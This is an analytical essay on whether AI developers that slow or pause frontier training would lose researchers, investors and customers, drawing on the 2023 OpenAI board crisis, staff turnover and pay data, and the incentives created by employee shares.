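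Cash lets a developer keep operating for a while without having to satisfy nervous investors. Anthropic announced its delay eleven days after its shares began trading. The proceeds of the share sale and the cash it held in June would cover at most about a quarter of its compute and other commitments, though these fall due over many years. A company that needed to raise money during a pause would be in a much weaker position, since investors could make new funding conditional on ending the pause.

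Good evidence that a model is dangerous should reduce the number of staff who leave and make rivals more likely to slow down too. Its effect on customers is less clear. If Anthropic proved that its next model was dangerous, some buyers would admire its honesty and others would worry about the model they already use.

The outcome probably depends most on what rivals do. If they slow down too, the developer keeps its relative position and nobody gains much by leaving. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal, would have all frontier developers pause certain work whenever one of them finds sufficiently dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have less to fear from reporting its findings. A reader of Ruby's story suggested a more modest measure, a private channel through which each chief executive could register willingness to discuss a pause. It would put two of them in touch only if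 both had registered, so neither would have to go first.

Any agreement to slow down would need verification. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warn that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that a developer that secretly carried on could take the lead. A developer that expects its rivals to cheat must still decide whether to slow down alone.

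### Questions that evidence could answer

The three views lead to different predictions about what happens when a developer slows down:

- Do researchers leave, and do they go to faster rivals? The flight argument predicts that many will. The trust argument predicts that most will stay and that others may join.
- Will researchers who worry about risk accept less money or weaker models to work for a cautious developer, or do they choose one only when it is also winning?
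- For how many months can a developer pay for compute it has already booked, and how much of that capacity can it put to other uses or resell?
- Do investors sell or withhold funding when a developer announces a delay, and does it help if the developer publishes its reasons? On the conditional view, they should react much more to a long, unexplained pause than to a short one.
- How quickly do customers switch when a rival has a better model, and do they come back when the developer catches up?
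- Has any developer delayed a model because a rival did so first? The signalling argument needs at least some cases of this.
- Do the people, chips and customers that a developer loses make its rivals faster than they would have been anyway?

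## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023

No frontier developer has lost most of its researchers at once. OpenAI came closest in November 2023, when nearly all its employees threatened to leave for Microsoft after the board dismissed Sam Altman. The episode is the obvious precedent for the argument that researchers would leave a developer that slows down, although OpenAI's board had not ordered a slowdown.

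A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI's business at the time. The directors' duty was to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people at most kinds of work, benefits all of humanity. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur on the board, later testified that she had thought OpenAI was "structured to resist pressure from investors", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports. She testified in a lawsuit against the company by Elon Musk, one of its co-founders, which went to trial in spring 2026. Much of the evidence about the directors' reasoning comes from that case.

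### The five days

On Thursday 16 November, four of the six directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive (Field, 2026, *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*). The four were McCauley, OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, Helen Toner of Georgetown University, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora. Altman and Greg Brockman held the other two seats.

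The board announced the decision on Friday, saying that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) describes a leaked memo in which Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, blamed "a breakdown in communication" and ruled out any problem with the company's safety practices. The directors also removed Brockman from the board. He resigned from the company that day, as did three senior researchers.

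Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and other investors spent the weekend trying to get Altman and Brockman rehired. On Sunday night Murati told a director that she planned to bring them back. The board instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Dozens of employees announced they were leaving. Microsoft then said it would hire both men, and any colleagues who wanted to join them, in a new research subsidiary.

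The staff letter became public on Monday morning. The signatories called the directors "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and demanded that all of them resign, that the board appoint two new lead independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. Otherwise, they wrote, they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but they then said they would take this step "imminently", so it is hard to tell whether each person was committing to leave or keeping the option open. About 500 people had signed when the press first reported the letter, and more than 700 had by the afternoon. By the end of the day, 747 of 770 employees, or 97%, had signed, according to *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times. Sutskever, who had publicly apologised for his part in the firing, was among them.

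Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed on Altman's return, and by Wednesday 22 November he was chief executive again. The staff did not get everything they had asked for. D'Angelo stayed on a new three-person board with Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, and the economist Larry Summers. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back at first, and Altman agreed to an outside investigation, which concluded in March 2024 that his behaviour "did not mandate removal".

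### Why the threat was credible

Employees who threaten to resign together are usually in a weak position, because each needs a new job and can't be sure that the others will leave. Microsoft removed much of that uncertainty in a weekend, and the employees could state in their letter that it had promised all of them jobs. Nadella later testified that Microsoft had finished the legal work for the subsidiary within 24 hours and had estimated the cost of taking on Altman and the staff at nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That was almost twice the $13 billion Microsoft had pledged to invest in OpenAI, and about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, though Altman and the other leaders would presumably have taken a large part of it.

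Staff who moved to Microsoft could also probably have carried on with similar hardware and many of the same methods. A researcher who joins a rival normally has to leave both behind. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's computing power, and had diverted scarce capacity from its own AI teams because it could not build two supercomputers. GeekWire reports that Nadella also wanted Microsoft to have access to the intellectual property that came out of the partnership.

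OpenAI's staff had a financial reason to want Altman back quickly. Investors led by the venture firm Thrive Capital were preparing a tender offer for employees' shares that valued the company at $86 billion. Thrive had not yet sent the money, and the sale was at risk if Altman did not return. Other sellers had been offering blocks of shares at prices that valued OpenAI at more than $100 billion. South China Morning Post reports that this market dried up on the Friday Altman was fired, with hundreds of millions of dollars of deals pending.

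Many employees were also loyal to Altman or angry with the board. They posted "OpenAI is nothing without its people" on social media, and he replied to several with hearts. McCauley testified that the directors had heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The board did little to defend its decision. It had evidence, much of it from Murati, but Toner complained at the trial that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much she had contributed to the decision. Even Nadella never got a clear account of why the board had acted, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become the next IBM*.

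Peer pressure probably also increased the number of signatures. By Monday night only about two dozen people had not signed, and their colleagues could presumably work out who they were. Toner has since said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman.

### Pressure from investors and rivals

OpenAI's investors could not vote the directors out, so they looked for other ways to pressure them. Thrive, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global all worked to bring Altman back. Some investors explored legal action, which one person at a fund said "could come as soon as tomorrow". Others considered writing their holdings down to zero. A write-down would have taken no cash from OpenAI, but it would have made raising more money harder, and it was apparently meant to make the directors resign. Microsoft signalled that it would accept Altman's return to OpenAI if the board stepped down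 and the company changed its governance to prevent another such upheaval.

The directors also faced personal pressure. Toner accused the company of using an "intimidation tactic" to make her reinstate Altman, according to Fortune (2023). Khosla, whose firm was an early investor in OpenAI, wrote in The Information that the directors had misapplied effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and could have delayed AI's benefits for everyone.

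Apart from Microsoft's plan, none of this moved money to a competitor. The investors already owned their shares and could hardly have sold them that weekend, so their best chance of protecting their investment was to save OpenAI. An investor deciding whether to put new money into a company during a pause can refuse much more easily.

Rivals went after OpenAI's staff at once. An investor in the company described them as "crawling all over" its researchers. Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, offered to match the pay of any who resigned, and Mustafa Suleyman invited them to join Inflection, the start-up he then ran. The Irish Times reports that Anthropic and another developer, Cohere, also heard from OpenAI customers who wanted a backup supplier. These customers were looking because they worried that OpenAI might collapse, not because they had found a better model. Customers of a company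 that announced a six-week training delay would have little reason for that fear.

### What the board was trying to do

The staff's reaction would be much better evidence about slowdowns if the directors had fired Altman to slow OpenAI down. But within weeks, Toner told the Wall Street Journal that the firing was about a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety, according to Fortune.

Most of the later testimony agrees with her. Sutskever had sent the three independent directors a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In an October 2025 deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), he said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year and had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. Toner testified that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social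 media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media*). Murati, who supplied most of Sutskever's screenshots, described her own concerns as "completely management related". Altman told the jury that there had been "misunderstandings" and that he had not tried to deceive the board (ABC7 News, *Musk v. Altman live updates*).

Safety did play a part in the dispute. One allegation was that Altman had misled colleagues about whether GPT-4 Turbo, a new model, needed a safety review before release. Sutskever had heard this only from Murati, and he conceded under oath that he did not know whether the review had taken place. The South China Morning Post also reported during the crisis that Sutskever and Altman had clashed over how quickly to develop and sell AI.

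Shear, the new chief executive, had long argued for more caution, which helped him win over the directors. Some employees may therefore have signed the letter because they expected him to slow them down. But Shear wanted to keep selling OpenAI's models, and the board supported this. In the letter, employees complained that the board had replaced Murati "against the best interests of the company", but they did not accuse Shear of being too cautious.

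### Whether the staff would have gone

Nobody knows how many of the 747 would have resigned. The directors were at first willing to risk the resignations, according to The Irish Times. Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's removal. He changed sides because he thought that otherwise "the company would be destroyed", as quoted in Observer.

Microsoft's Satya Nadella testified that he hired Altman and Brockman partly to stop them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News. On Monday morning Murati asked him for a public statement of support, saying it was important not to "lose researchers to Demis or Elon", meaning Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk. Nadella and Murati evidently thought researchers might scatter to several rivals if nobody kept them together.

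The signatures are weaker evidence that employees wanted to work for Altman at Microsoft than their number suggests. Murati signed first, Field reports, and Sutskever also signed the letter demanding Altman's return, although they were two of the people who had done most to build the case against him. They had discussed removing him "for a long time", according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so their signatures are not good evidence that they wanted to follow him. Other employees may also have signed mainly to end the crisis. Employees risk little by making such a threat if it is likely to succeed, because they then won't have to carry it out.

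In a meeting after Altman's firing, OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed if he did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever's testimony, Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. Murati told Altman in a text message that the directors "don't care if everyone quits".

Toner's reply makes sense if destroying OpenAI would stop or slow its work, but much less sense if the whole staff would move to Microsoft and build similar systems under Altman, with no nonprofit board above them. Toner later testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the mission, according to California Insider's *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*. This is close to the flight argument, because directors who were apparently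 willing to lose the company had less reason to let it fail once its work could continue elsewhere.

The board also considered a merger in which a competitor, Anthropic, would take over OpenAI's leadership, and discussed it during the weekend with Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Sutskever recalled that Anthropic was excited but raised practical obstacles, and that the talks were extremely brief. He opposed the idea and thought the other directors, especially Toner, were much more supportive. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, Toner described the merger at the trial as one of several difficult options when the entire executive team was threatening to resign and Murati no longer wanted to serve as interim chief executive. Although a merger would have given the board new leaders, it would not have given the staff a reason to turn Microsoft down.

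### What follows for a slowdown

The crisis supports part of the flight argument by showing that nearly all the staff of a frontier developer can threaten within days to leave as a group, and that another company may be willing to spend billions to take them on. It is much weaker evidence that staff would threaten to leave because of a slowdown.

OpenAI's employees had lost a leader many of them admired, without an explanation, while a share sale was pending. Pay, loyalty and anger were all reasons to sign the letter, so the signatures don't show which mattered most. Comparing employees who held few shares with those who held many would probably reveal little, because 97% of the company signed.

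In a slowdown, some of these motives could keep employees at a company while others could lead them to leave. Altman and Amodei were running their companies when those companies held back work in 2026, so employees loyal to either man had a reason to stay. A chief executive who orders a pause can also explain it, whereas OpenAI's board failed to explain why it had fired Altman. Employees could still leave over pay, particularly if a company paused just before they were due to sell shares. A board that imposed a pause on an unwilling chief executive would be in a position much more like that of OpenAI's directors in 2023.

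It would be harder today to find a company that could hire a leading AI developer's whole staff. Microsoft could offer to hire all of OpenAI's because it already ran OpenAI's computers, had a stake in its technology and had to take on only 770 people. Anthropic has about seven times as many employees and was worth about $2 trillion when it listed. If the cost of hiring a whole staff rose in proportion to the company's valuation, a rival would need more than $500 billion to hire all of Anthropic's. Hiring a few dozen of its most important researchers would cost far less and might do nearly as much damage.

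The case is better evidence of the limits of a board's power. OpenAI's directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they had no successor the staff would accept and no public support from the executives who had complained to them. Sutskever blamed a rushed process and the board's inexperience. Toner thought Murati could have given the decision legitimacy but was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". If Toner is right, one respected executive might have changed the outcome, and the staff's revolt was less inevitable than it looks from the final count.

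The failed attempt also left the board with fewer people inclined to challenge Altman, since Toner, McCauley and Sutskever all lost their seats. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience", The Mendocino Voice reports. In May 2024, Toner and McCauley argued that OpenAI's self-governance had not been enough to protect the public without regulation, according to Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* (2024). Industry-wide regulation would at least have weakened employees' threat to leave for Microsoft, because the same rules would have applied there.

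## How often AI researchers change laboratories, and why

Some of a developer's staff would leave in any given six weeks even if it never slowed down. Only those who would otherwise have stayed count as losses from a slowdown. Estimating their number requires knowing roughly how many people normally leave.

### Normal turnover

The most widely quoted figures come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through public LinkedIn profiles. After two years, Anthropic still employed 80% of its new hires, Google DeepMind 78%, OpenAI 67% and Meta 64%. If people left at a steady rate, Anthropic lost roughly 11% of them a year, DeepMind 12%, OpenAI 18% and Meta 20%.

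These figures cover all employees, including salespeople and recruiters, and people don't always keep their profiles up to date. Meta's figure is for the whole company because its AI group has no separate profile. Anthropic's figure is also old, since it covers people who joined between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*, so most of its present staff of more than 5,000 joined too late to be included.

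The newest edition, SignalFire (2026), puts attrition at about 9% for engineers at large technology companies and about 13% for sales and design staff. It gives no retention figures for individual laboratories. If engineers at AI developers also leave less often than other staff, the earlier figures somewhat overstate how many technical staff leave.

In August 2026, the British firm Zeki Data used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies, leaving out managers, executives and non-technical staff. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that for each person who left in 2025, Anthropic hired 22, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3. DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

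A high ratio of hires to leavers can mean that few people leave or that the company is hiring very fast. Zeki's growth figures help distinguish the two. If a company's headcount grows by a fraction *g* in a year and it hires *R* people for each one who leaves, the leavers equal *g*/(*R* − 1) of the staff it had at the start. Anthropic's research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year, so its leavers would be 1.52/21, or about 7%. OpenAI's grew by 97%, which gives about 21%. These estimates are rough because the growth rates are averages since 2022 and the ratios are for 2025 only, but they are not far from SignalFire's yearly losses of 11% for Anthropic and 18% for OpenAI.

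Mint's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war* reports a 2025 count by SignalFire, which found that Anthropic was hiring engineers only 2.68 times as fast as it lost them, compared with 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. At Anthropic's rate of growth, that ratio would mean that the number of people leaving in a year equalled about 90% of its staff at the start of that year, which is inconsistent with SignalFire's own retention figure. However, the two firms rank the companies in the same order, and that order is probably more reliable than any single ratio.

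If Anthropic's 5,300 employees leave as often as the early Anthropic recruits in SignalFire's data did, about 70 would leave during a six-week delay anyway. At OpenAI's rate, about 120 would. A few well-known departures would therefore be almost no evidence that the delay drove people away. Even twenty extra resignations would be hard to distinguish from chance, particularly since colleagues often leave together.

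### Where the leavers go

The argument that researchers would abandon a developer that slows down also requires them to move to rivals that are still racing, and many departing researchers do. Nolan reports that of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The other 40% went elsewhere.

Some of that 40% start companies. In August Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to found Discovery Loop. Google's parent company, Alphabet, helped fund it, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on game-playing systems such as AlphaGo, founded the London company Ineffable Intelligence, which raised $1.1 billion in its first funding round. Such departures don't immediately speed up OpenAI or Anthropic.

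Moves between the leading laboratories have tended to favour Anthropic. In 2025 SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio for DeepMind was nearly eleven to one. The companies' relative sizes may explain part of this. If two companies each lose 1% of their staff to the other, and one is five times larger, five people will move to the smaller company for every one who moves to the larger. SignalFire thought some of the imbalance was to be expected, because Anthropic was a fashionable start-up and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

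Frontier developers also recruit heavily from companies that are not at the frontier. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked the companies that each laboratory hires from. Google was first and Meta second for both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's other main sources were Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and Databricks, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was a main source for the other. A developer that slowed down might therefore find it harder to recruit from the big technology companies well before it lost many people to its closest rival. That could matter more than resignations to a company that has been more than doubling its technical staff each year.

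Chinese developers compete for some of the same researchers. The Vietnamese outlet VietTimes reports that Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at DeepMind, joined ByteDance in February 2025, and that Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent that December. If American developers agreed to slow down together, their researchers could still leave for faster-moving Chinese developers, although most would have to move to another country.

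### Pay

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to return to the frontier of AI by hiring researchers from its rivals. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, personally approached researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and Apple for his new Superintelligence Labs. TechRepublic describes pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and possibly more than a billion.

Amodei refused to match these offers. He argued that it would be unfair to pay someone ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague because Zuckerberg had happened to pick them. He said some of his employees would not even talk to Zuckerberg, and that Meta was trying to buy "alignment with the mission". By then Meta had hired at least two people from Anthropic, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin. Mint reports that both had previously spent years at Meta. Altman conceded that OpenAI had lost "a few great people" but claimed that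 none of its best people had accepted Meta's offers.

So offers of very large sums persuaded fewer people to move than one might expect. But both chief executives had an interest in saying so, and neither company was slowing down. Anthropic's employees were refusing Meta's money while their own company was doing extremely well and its shares were rising in value. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that mission and culture matter more when the pay on offer isn't hugely different. He also thought a company's appeal was cyclical, because people want to work for whichever company has the hottest model. If he is right, a developer that paused for long enough to fall behind would lose some of the appeal that helped Anthropic keep its staff when Meta tried to hire them.

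Money did not keep researchers at Meta either. Only three of the 14 researchers who wrote the 2023 paper on its Llama model still worked there in August 2025.

### Shares, and the price at which leaving pays

Unvested shares are the main financial reason for a researcher to stay. On 30 June 2026, Anthropic's outstanding stock options were worth $98.2 billion more than it would cost to exercise them, according to IBTimes UK. Holders could already exercise about $50.1 billion of that, and the remaining $48 billion or so had not vested. Anthropic had also granted restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later, and expected to record $23.7 billion of expense on them over about two years.

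Employees keep the vested half wherever they work, so it gives them no financial reason to stay. It may make leaving easier, because someone who already owns several million dollars' worth of shares can afford to choose a job for the work, which could be at a faster laboratory or a more cautious one.

Anthropic's share sales before its listing did little to keep employees from leaving. In May 2025 the company offered to buy back up to 20% of each person's shares, capped at $2 million per person. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that the offer was open to current and former employees with at least two years' service. Former employees could also sell in April 2026, when Anthropic arranged a tender offer worth $4.66 billion. At OpenAI in November 2023, by contrast, a pending share sale gave staff a reason to want the crisis over immediately.

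The April sale was at $25.91 a share. The shares closed at just over $97 on their first day of public trading in November (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). An employee with unvested shares therefore had nearly four times as much to lose by resigning in November as in April, and a rival had to offer nearly four times as much to replace those shares. When the share price falls, employees lose less by resigning and rivals can replace their shares for less.

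Suppose an Anthropic researcher has $2 million in shares that will vest over the next two years. A rival offers the same salary and $1.5 million of its own shares, vesting over the same period. The researcher likes the current job enough to give up $300,000 to keep it. These numbers are illustrative.

| Fall in Anthropic's share price | Value of unvested shares | Gain from leaving, money only | Gain after allowing for liking the job |
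|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $2.0 million | −$0.5 million | −$0.8 million |
| 25% | $1.5 million | 0 | −$0.3 million |
| 40% | $1.2 million | +$0.3 million | 0 |
| 50% | $1.0 million | +$0.5 million | +$0.2 million |

If only money matters, a researcher gains by leaving once the share price has fallen by more than 25%. If the researcher also values the present job for its own sake, at $300,000, the price has to fall by more than 40%. In general, the researcher is better off leaving when the price has fallen by more than 1 − (*R* − *c*)/*V*, where *V* is the value of the unvested shares before the fall, *R* is the rival's offer and *c* is what the present job is worth to the researcher for its own sake.

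The fall in share price matters because of how companies usually grant shares. An existing employee has a fixed number of shares, which lose value as the price falls. A rival usually sets a new offer in dollars, then converts it into shares at the current price. If a slowdown frightened investors away from every AI company at once, the rival's new offer would still be worth $1.5 million on paper, though the rival might start making smaller offers.

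The researcher's decision also depends on where they expect the share price to go. If the price has fallen by 40% but the researcher thinks it will recover half the loss before the shares vest, they should act as if it had fallen by 20%, and stay. This is one reason a developer should lose fewer researchers during a short pause with a clear end than during an open-ended one.

The developer could make up for a 40% fall in its share price by giving this researcher another $800,000 in shares, or $800 million in total for a thousand researchers in the same position. The larger sum is only about 3% of the expense Anthropic already expected to record on its restricted stock units. A company could probably keep most of the people it considered essential through a fall of that size. It would have much more trouble if the price stayed low for years, or if a rival raised its offer each time the company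 granted more shares.

Nothing close to a 40% fall has followed a slowdown so far. Anthropic's shares rose on the morning its training delay made headlines.

### The work itself, and the colleagues

Researchers want interesting work and enough chips to do it. VietTimes, citing Chinese media coverage of Alibaba's recruiting in North America, reports that candidates increasingly negotiate over computing power, research freedom and the chance to take part in releasing a model. A developer that stopped training large models could still offer computing power and research freedom, and might have more chips to spare for individual experiments. It would have little to offer someone who mainly wanted to release a new model that year.

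Google DeepMind is the best current example of how researchers react when a frontier developer loses ground. Three current and two former employees told Nolan that people had left because of cash-heavy offers from Meta and Microsoft, the shares that OpenAI and Anthropic could offer before listing, low morale, and frustration over Google's place in the AI race. The last reason supports the flight argument fairly directly, since it means people left at least partly because their employer seemed to be behind.

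Some researchers left DeepMind partly because it had sped up. To catch its rivals, it organised itself around improving and selling Gemini, and researchers who had come for open-ended science ended up building products. One former engineer said that anyone who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab". DeepMind also tightened its publishing rules, placing a six-month embargo on some papers so that competitors couldn't use them. Researchers like these might stay at a developer that slowed down if the slowdown gave them time for long-term science.

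The decline was also gradual. DeepMind's hires per departure took three years to fall from about twelve to two, and even then the company was gaining more technical staff than it lost. This suggests that falling behind for a few months would not by itself cause most of a laboratory's researchers to leave, though a sudden exodus remains possible at a company without Google's income.

Overall departure figures can understate the damage to a laboratory because colleagues follow one another. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the more research-minded people were setting up companies and "bringing some of their friends with them". Thirteen of the 29 people credited on DeepMind's paper about AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, have left the company. A developer that kept 95% of its researchers through a pause could still lose everyone who knew how to do one part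 of the work.

### Non-compete clauses

Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies were using very high pay and "strict noncompetes" to keep their best researchers. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving.

California law voids non-compete clauses for almost all employees. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all have their headquarters there, and a researcher in the state can resign and immediately join a rival, as long as they don't take trade secrets. DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete clause if it goes no further than necessary to protect the employer's legitimate interests.

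A clause that makes departing researchers wait before joining a rival would considerably weaken the argument that they would leave during a short pause. If the wait is six months, leaving a company that has paused for six weeks wouldn't get them back to frontier work any sooner. The clause would do much less to keep people through a two-year pause, and it does nothing to attract new recruits. Zeki found that DeepMind's share of technical hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East was 49% in 2022–23 and 18.6% three years later.

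### The prominent moves of 2026

Several of the best-known people in AI changed employers in 2026. If researchers routinely left careful companies for faster ones, we might expect some of these people to say that was why they moved.

Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, joined Anthropic. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* ranks this among the biggest moves of the year but gives no motive for it. John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, left Google for Anthropic in June, and two other AlphaFold researchers, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, soon followed. The Financial Times reported in July that DeepMind had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold2 authors during the previous year, many to projects related to Gemini. A dispute over direction is therefore a plausible explanation for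 the departures, but Nolan quotes no statement from Jumper about pace or caution.

Catherine Wu moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. Without a stated reason, the move is weak evidence that researchers leave cautious developers for less cautious rivals, even if Anthropic is the more cautious of the two, because dozens of people leave a company of Anthropic's size every couple of months.

On 17 June, Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google for OpenAI. He helped to invent the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, and led the development of Gemini with two colleagues. In his statement, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Google spent $2.7 billion to rehire AI legend Noam Shazeer*, he praised both teams and called the decision difficult, but did not mention speed, safety or caution. Financial Express' *‘Only took 10 years’* notes that he gave no public reason. OpenAI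 had confidentially filed to list its shares that month, so money may have played a part.

Shazeer had left Google once before. In 2021 he and a colleague, Daniel De Freitas, resigned and founded Character.AI after Google decided not to release Meena, a chatbot they wanted to make public. In 2024 Google paid $2.7 billion for a licensing deal that brought both of them back, along with part of their research team.

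*AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI，曾为Transformer作者和Gemini负责人* (2026), from the Chinese technology site Huxiu, argues that Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI for the same reason as before. It says his products still needed approval from several departments, which could take months, and that OpenAI suited his wish to release technology to users quickly. It also mentions Google's limits on what he could say inside the company. This is Huxiu's interpretation, and Shazeer has not confirmed it.

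Noam Shazeer's 2021 resignation from Google is still the clearest case here of a leading researcher leaving because an employer held a system back. It supports the claim that a cautious developer can lose someone very hard to replace. Google later spent billions to get him back, and Reuters' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to join IPO-bound OpenAI* describes him as a key figure in Gemini's catching up with ChatGPT. But he resigned because Google refused to release a finished product and had set no date for doing so, and he left for a start-up of his own. A six-week delay to a training run gives a researcher much less reason to be frustrated.

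A researcher who wants to work faster cannot be sure that a rival will move faster. Two months after Shazeer announced his move, OpenAI paused part of its training.

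## Whether safety-minded researchers go to cautious developers

Noam Shazeer first left Google because it would not release his chatbot. Other researchers complain instead that their employer moves too fast. According to the sorting claim, some of them will accept less money to work at a company that takes the risks seriously. If so, a developer that slowed down would lose some of its staff but also attract people who were unhappy at its rivals.

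### What people give up for work they believe in

The researcher in the earlier example would give up $300,000 to keep a job at Anthropic. Economists call this a compensating differential, meaning the pay a worker gives up for a job they value for other reasons, or the extra pay they demand for one they dislike.

It is hard to measure how much pay people give up for better working conditions, because the most able people tend to get both better pay and better conditions. Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing the several job offers each biologist had received before accepting one. Jobs that let a scientist take part in open science, for example by publishing results, paid less, and the discount for permission to publish was roughly a fifth to a quarter of salary. The discount showed up only when he compared offers to the same person.

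Scientists differ widely in how much they value the freedom to publish relative to pay. Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, asked more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering how they would trade one against the other. Some would not give up publishing for any amount of pay, but over a third would give it up for no extra pay. Roach and Sauermann (2022), in *Ability, Preferences, and Employee Job Choice*, followed 2,394 people from graduate school into industry and found that start-ups can hire very able people who like working in a start-up, even though start-ups pay about 17% less.

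Workers also accept lower pay at companies they regard as socially responsible. *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, by Krueger, Metzger and Wu, found in Swedish records that people earned about 9% less in more environmentally sustainable sectors, with a larger gap for skilled workers. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a real company and varied its job advertisements. Describing the work as socially oriented brought in 25% more applicants, about as many as a 36% rise in wages would have.

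These results make the sorting claim plausible. Discounts of 9% to 25% would equal $180,000 to $500,000 of the $2 million in unvested shares in the earlier example, so the assumed $300,000 is reasonable. But there are several reasons to be careful about applying the results to AI.

The pay discount depends on how many people an employer needs. A company that needs fifty researchers can hire the fifty who care most about safety. Anthropic has more than 5,000 employees, so it probably has to pay enough to attract many people who care much less. Also, nobody in these studies was choosing between very large sums, whereas rivals can offer an AI researcher more than any biologist in Stern's sample was offered.

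There is also little evidence on AI researchers of the kind Stern used. The closest is Amodei's claim that some Anthropic staff would not talk to Mark Zuckerberg. The case is similar because they had jobs at Anthropic and could have had offers from Meta. But Anthropic was thriving at the time, so we can't tell from their refusals what they would have given up for caution alone.

The same reasoning can work against a developer that slows down. Many researchers value building the strongest model in the world, and they would want extra pay to give that up. In the earlier example, a researcher who valued the present job at $300,000 for its own sake was better off leaving once the share price had fallen by more than 40%.

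Suppose a pause raises that value to $800,000 for a researcher who admires the decision. By the same formula, they would stay until the price had fallen by 65%. A colleague who dislikes the pause so much that the value drops to minus $300,000 would leave after a fall of 10%. One announcement can therefore make some researchers much harder for rivals to recruit and others much easier. Whether the developer gains overall depends on how many researchers are in each group and which ones it most needs to keep.

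### Where people went when they left over safety

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research when he left at the end of 2020. He and several colleagues founded Anthropic in 2021, largely because they disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about safety and the company's direction. The founders included people who had built GPT-3, then OpenAI's most capable language model. This is the best evidence that researchers who worry about AI can also be among the best at building it. But they started another company at the frontier rather than joining a slower one.

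The next large group left OpenAI after the board crisis. According to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, eight people known for their concerns about safety left in the few months to May 2024. They included Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, set up to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. Leike said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team was struggling to get compute, although OpenAI had promised it a fifth of its compute. OpenAI closed the team that week and spread its work across other groups.

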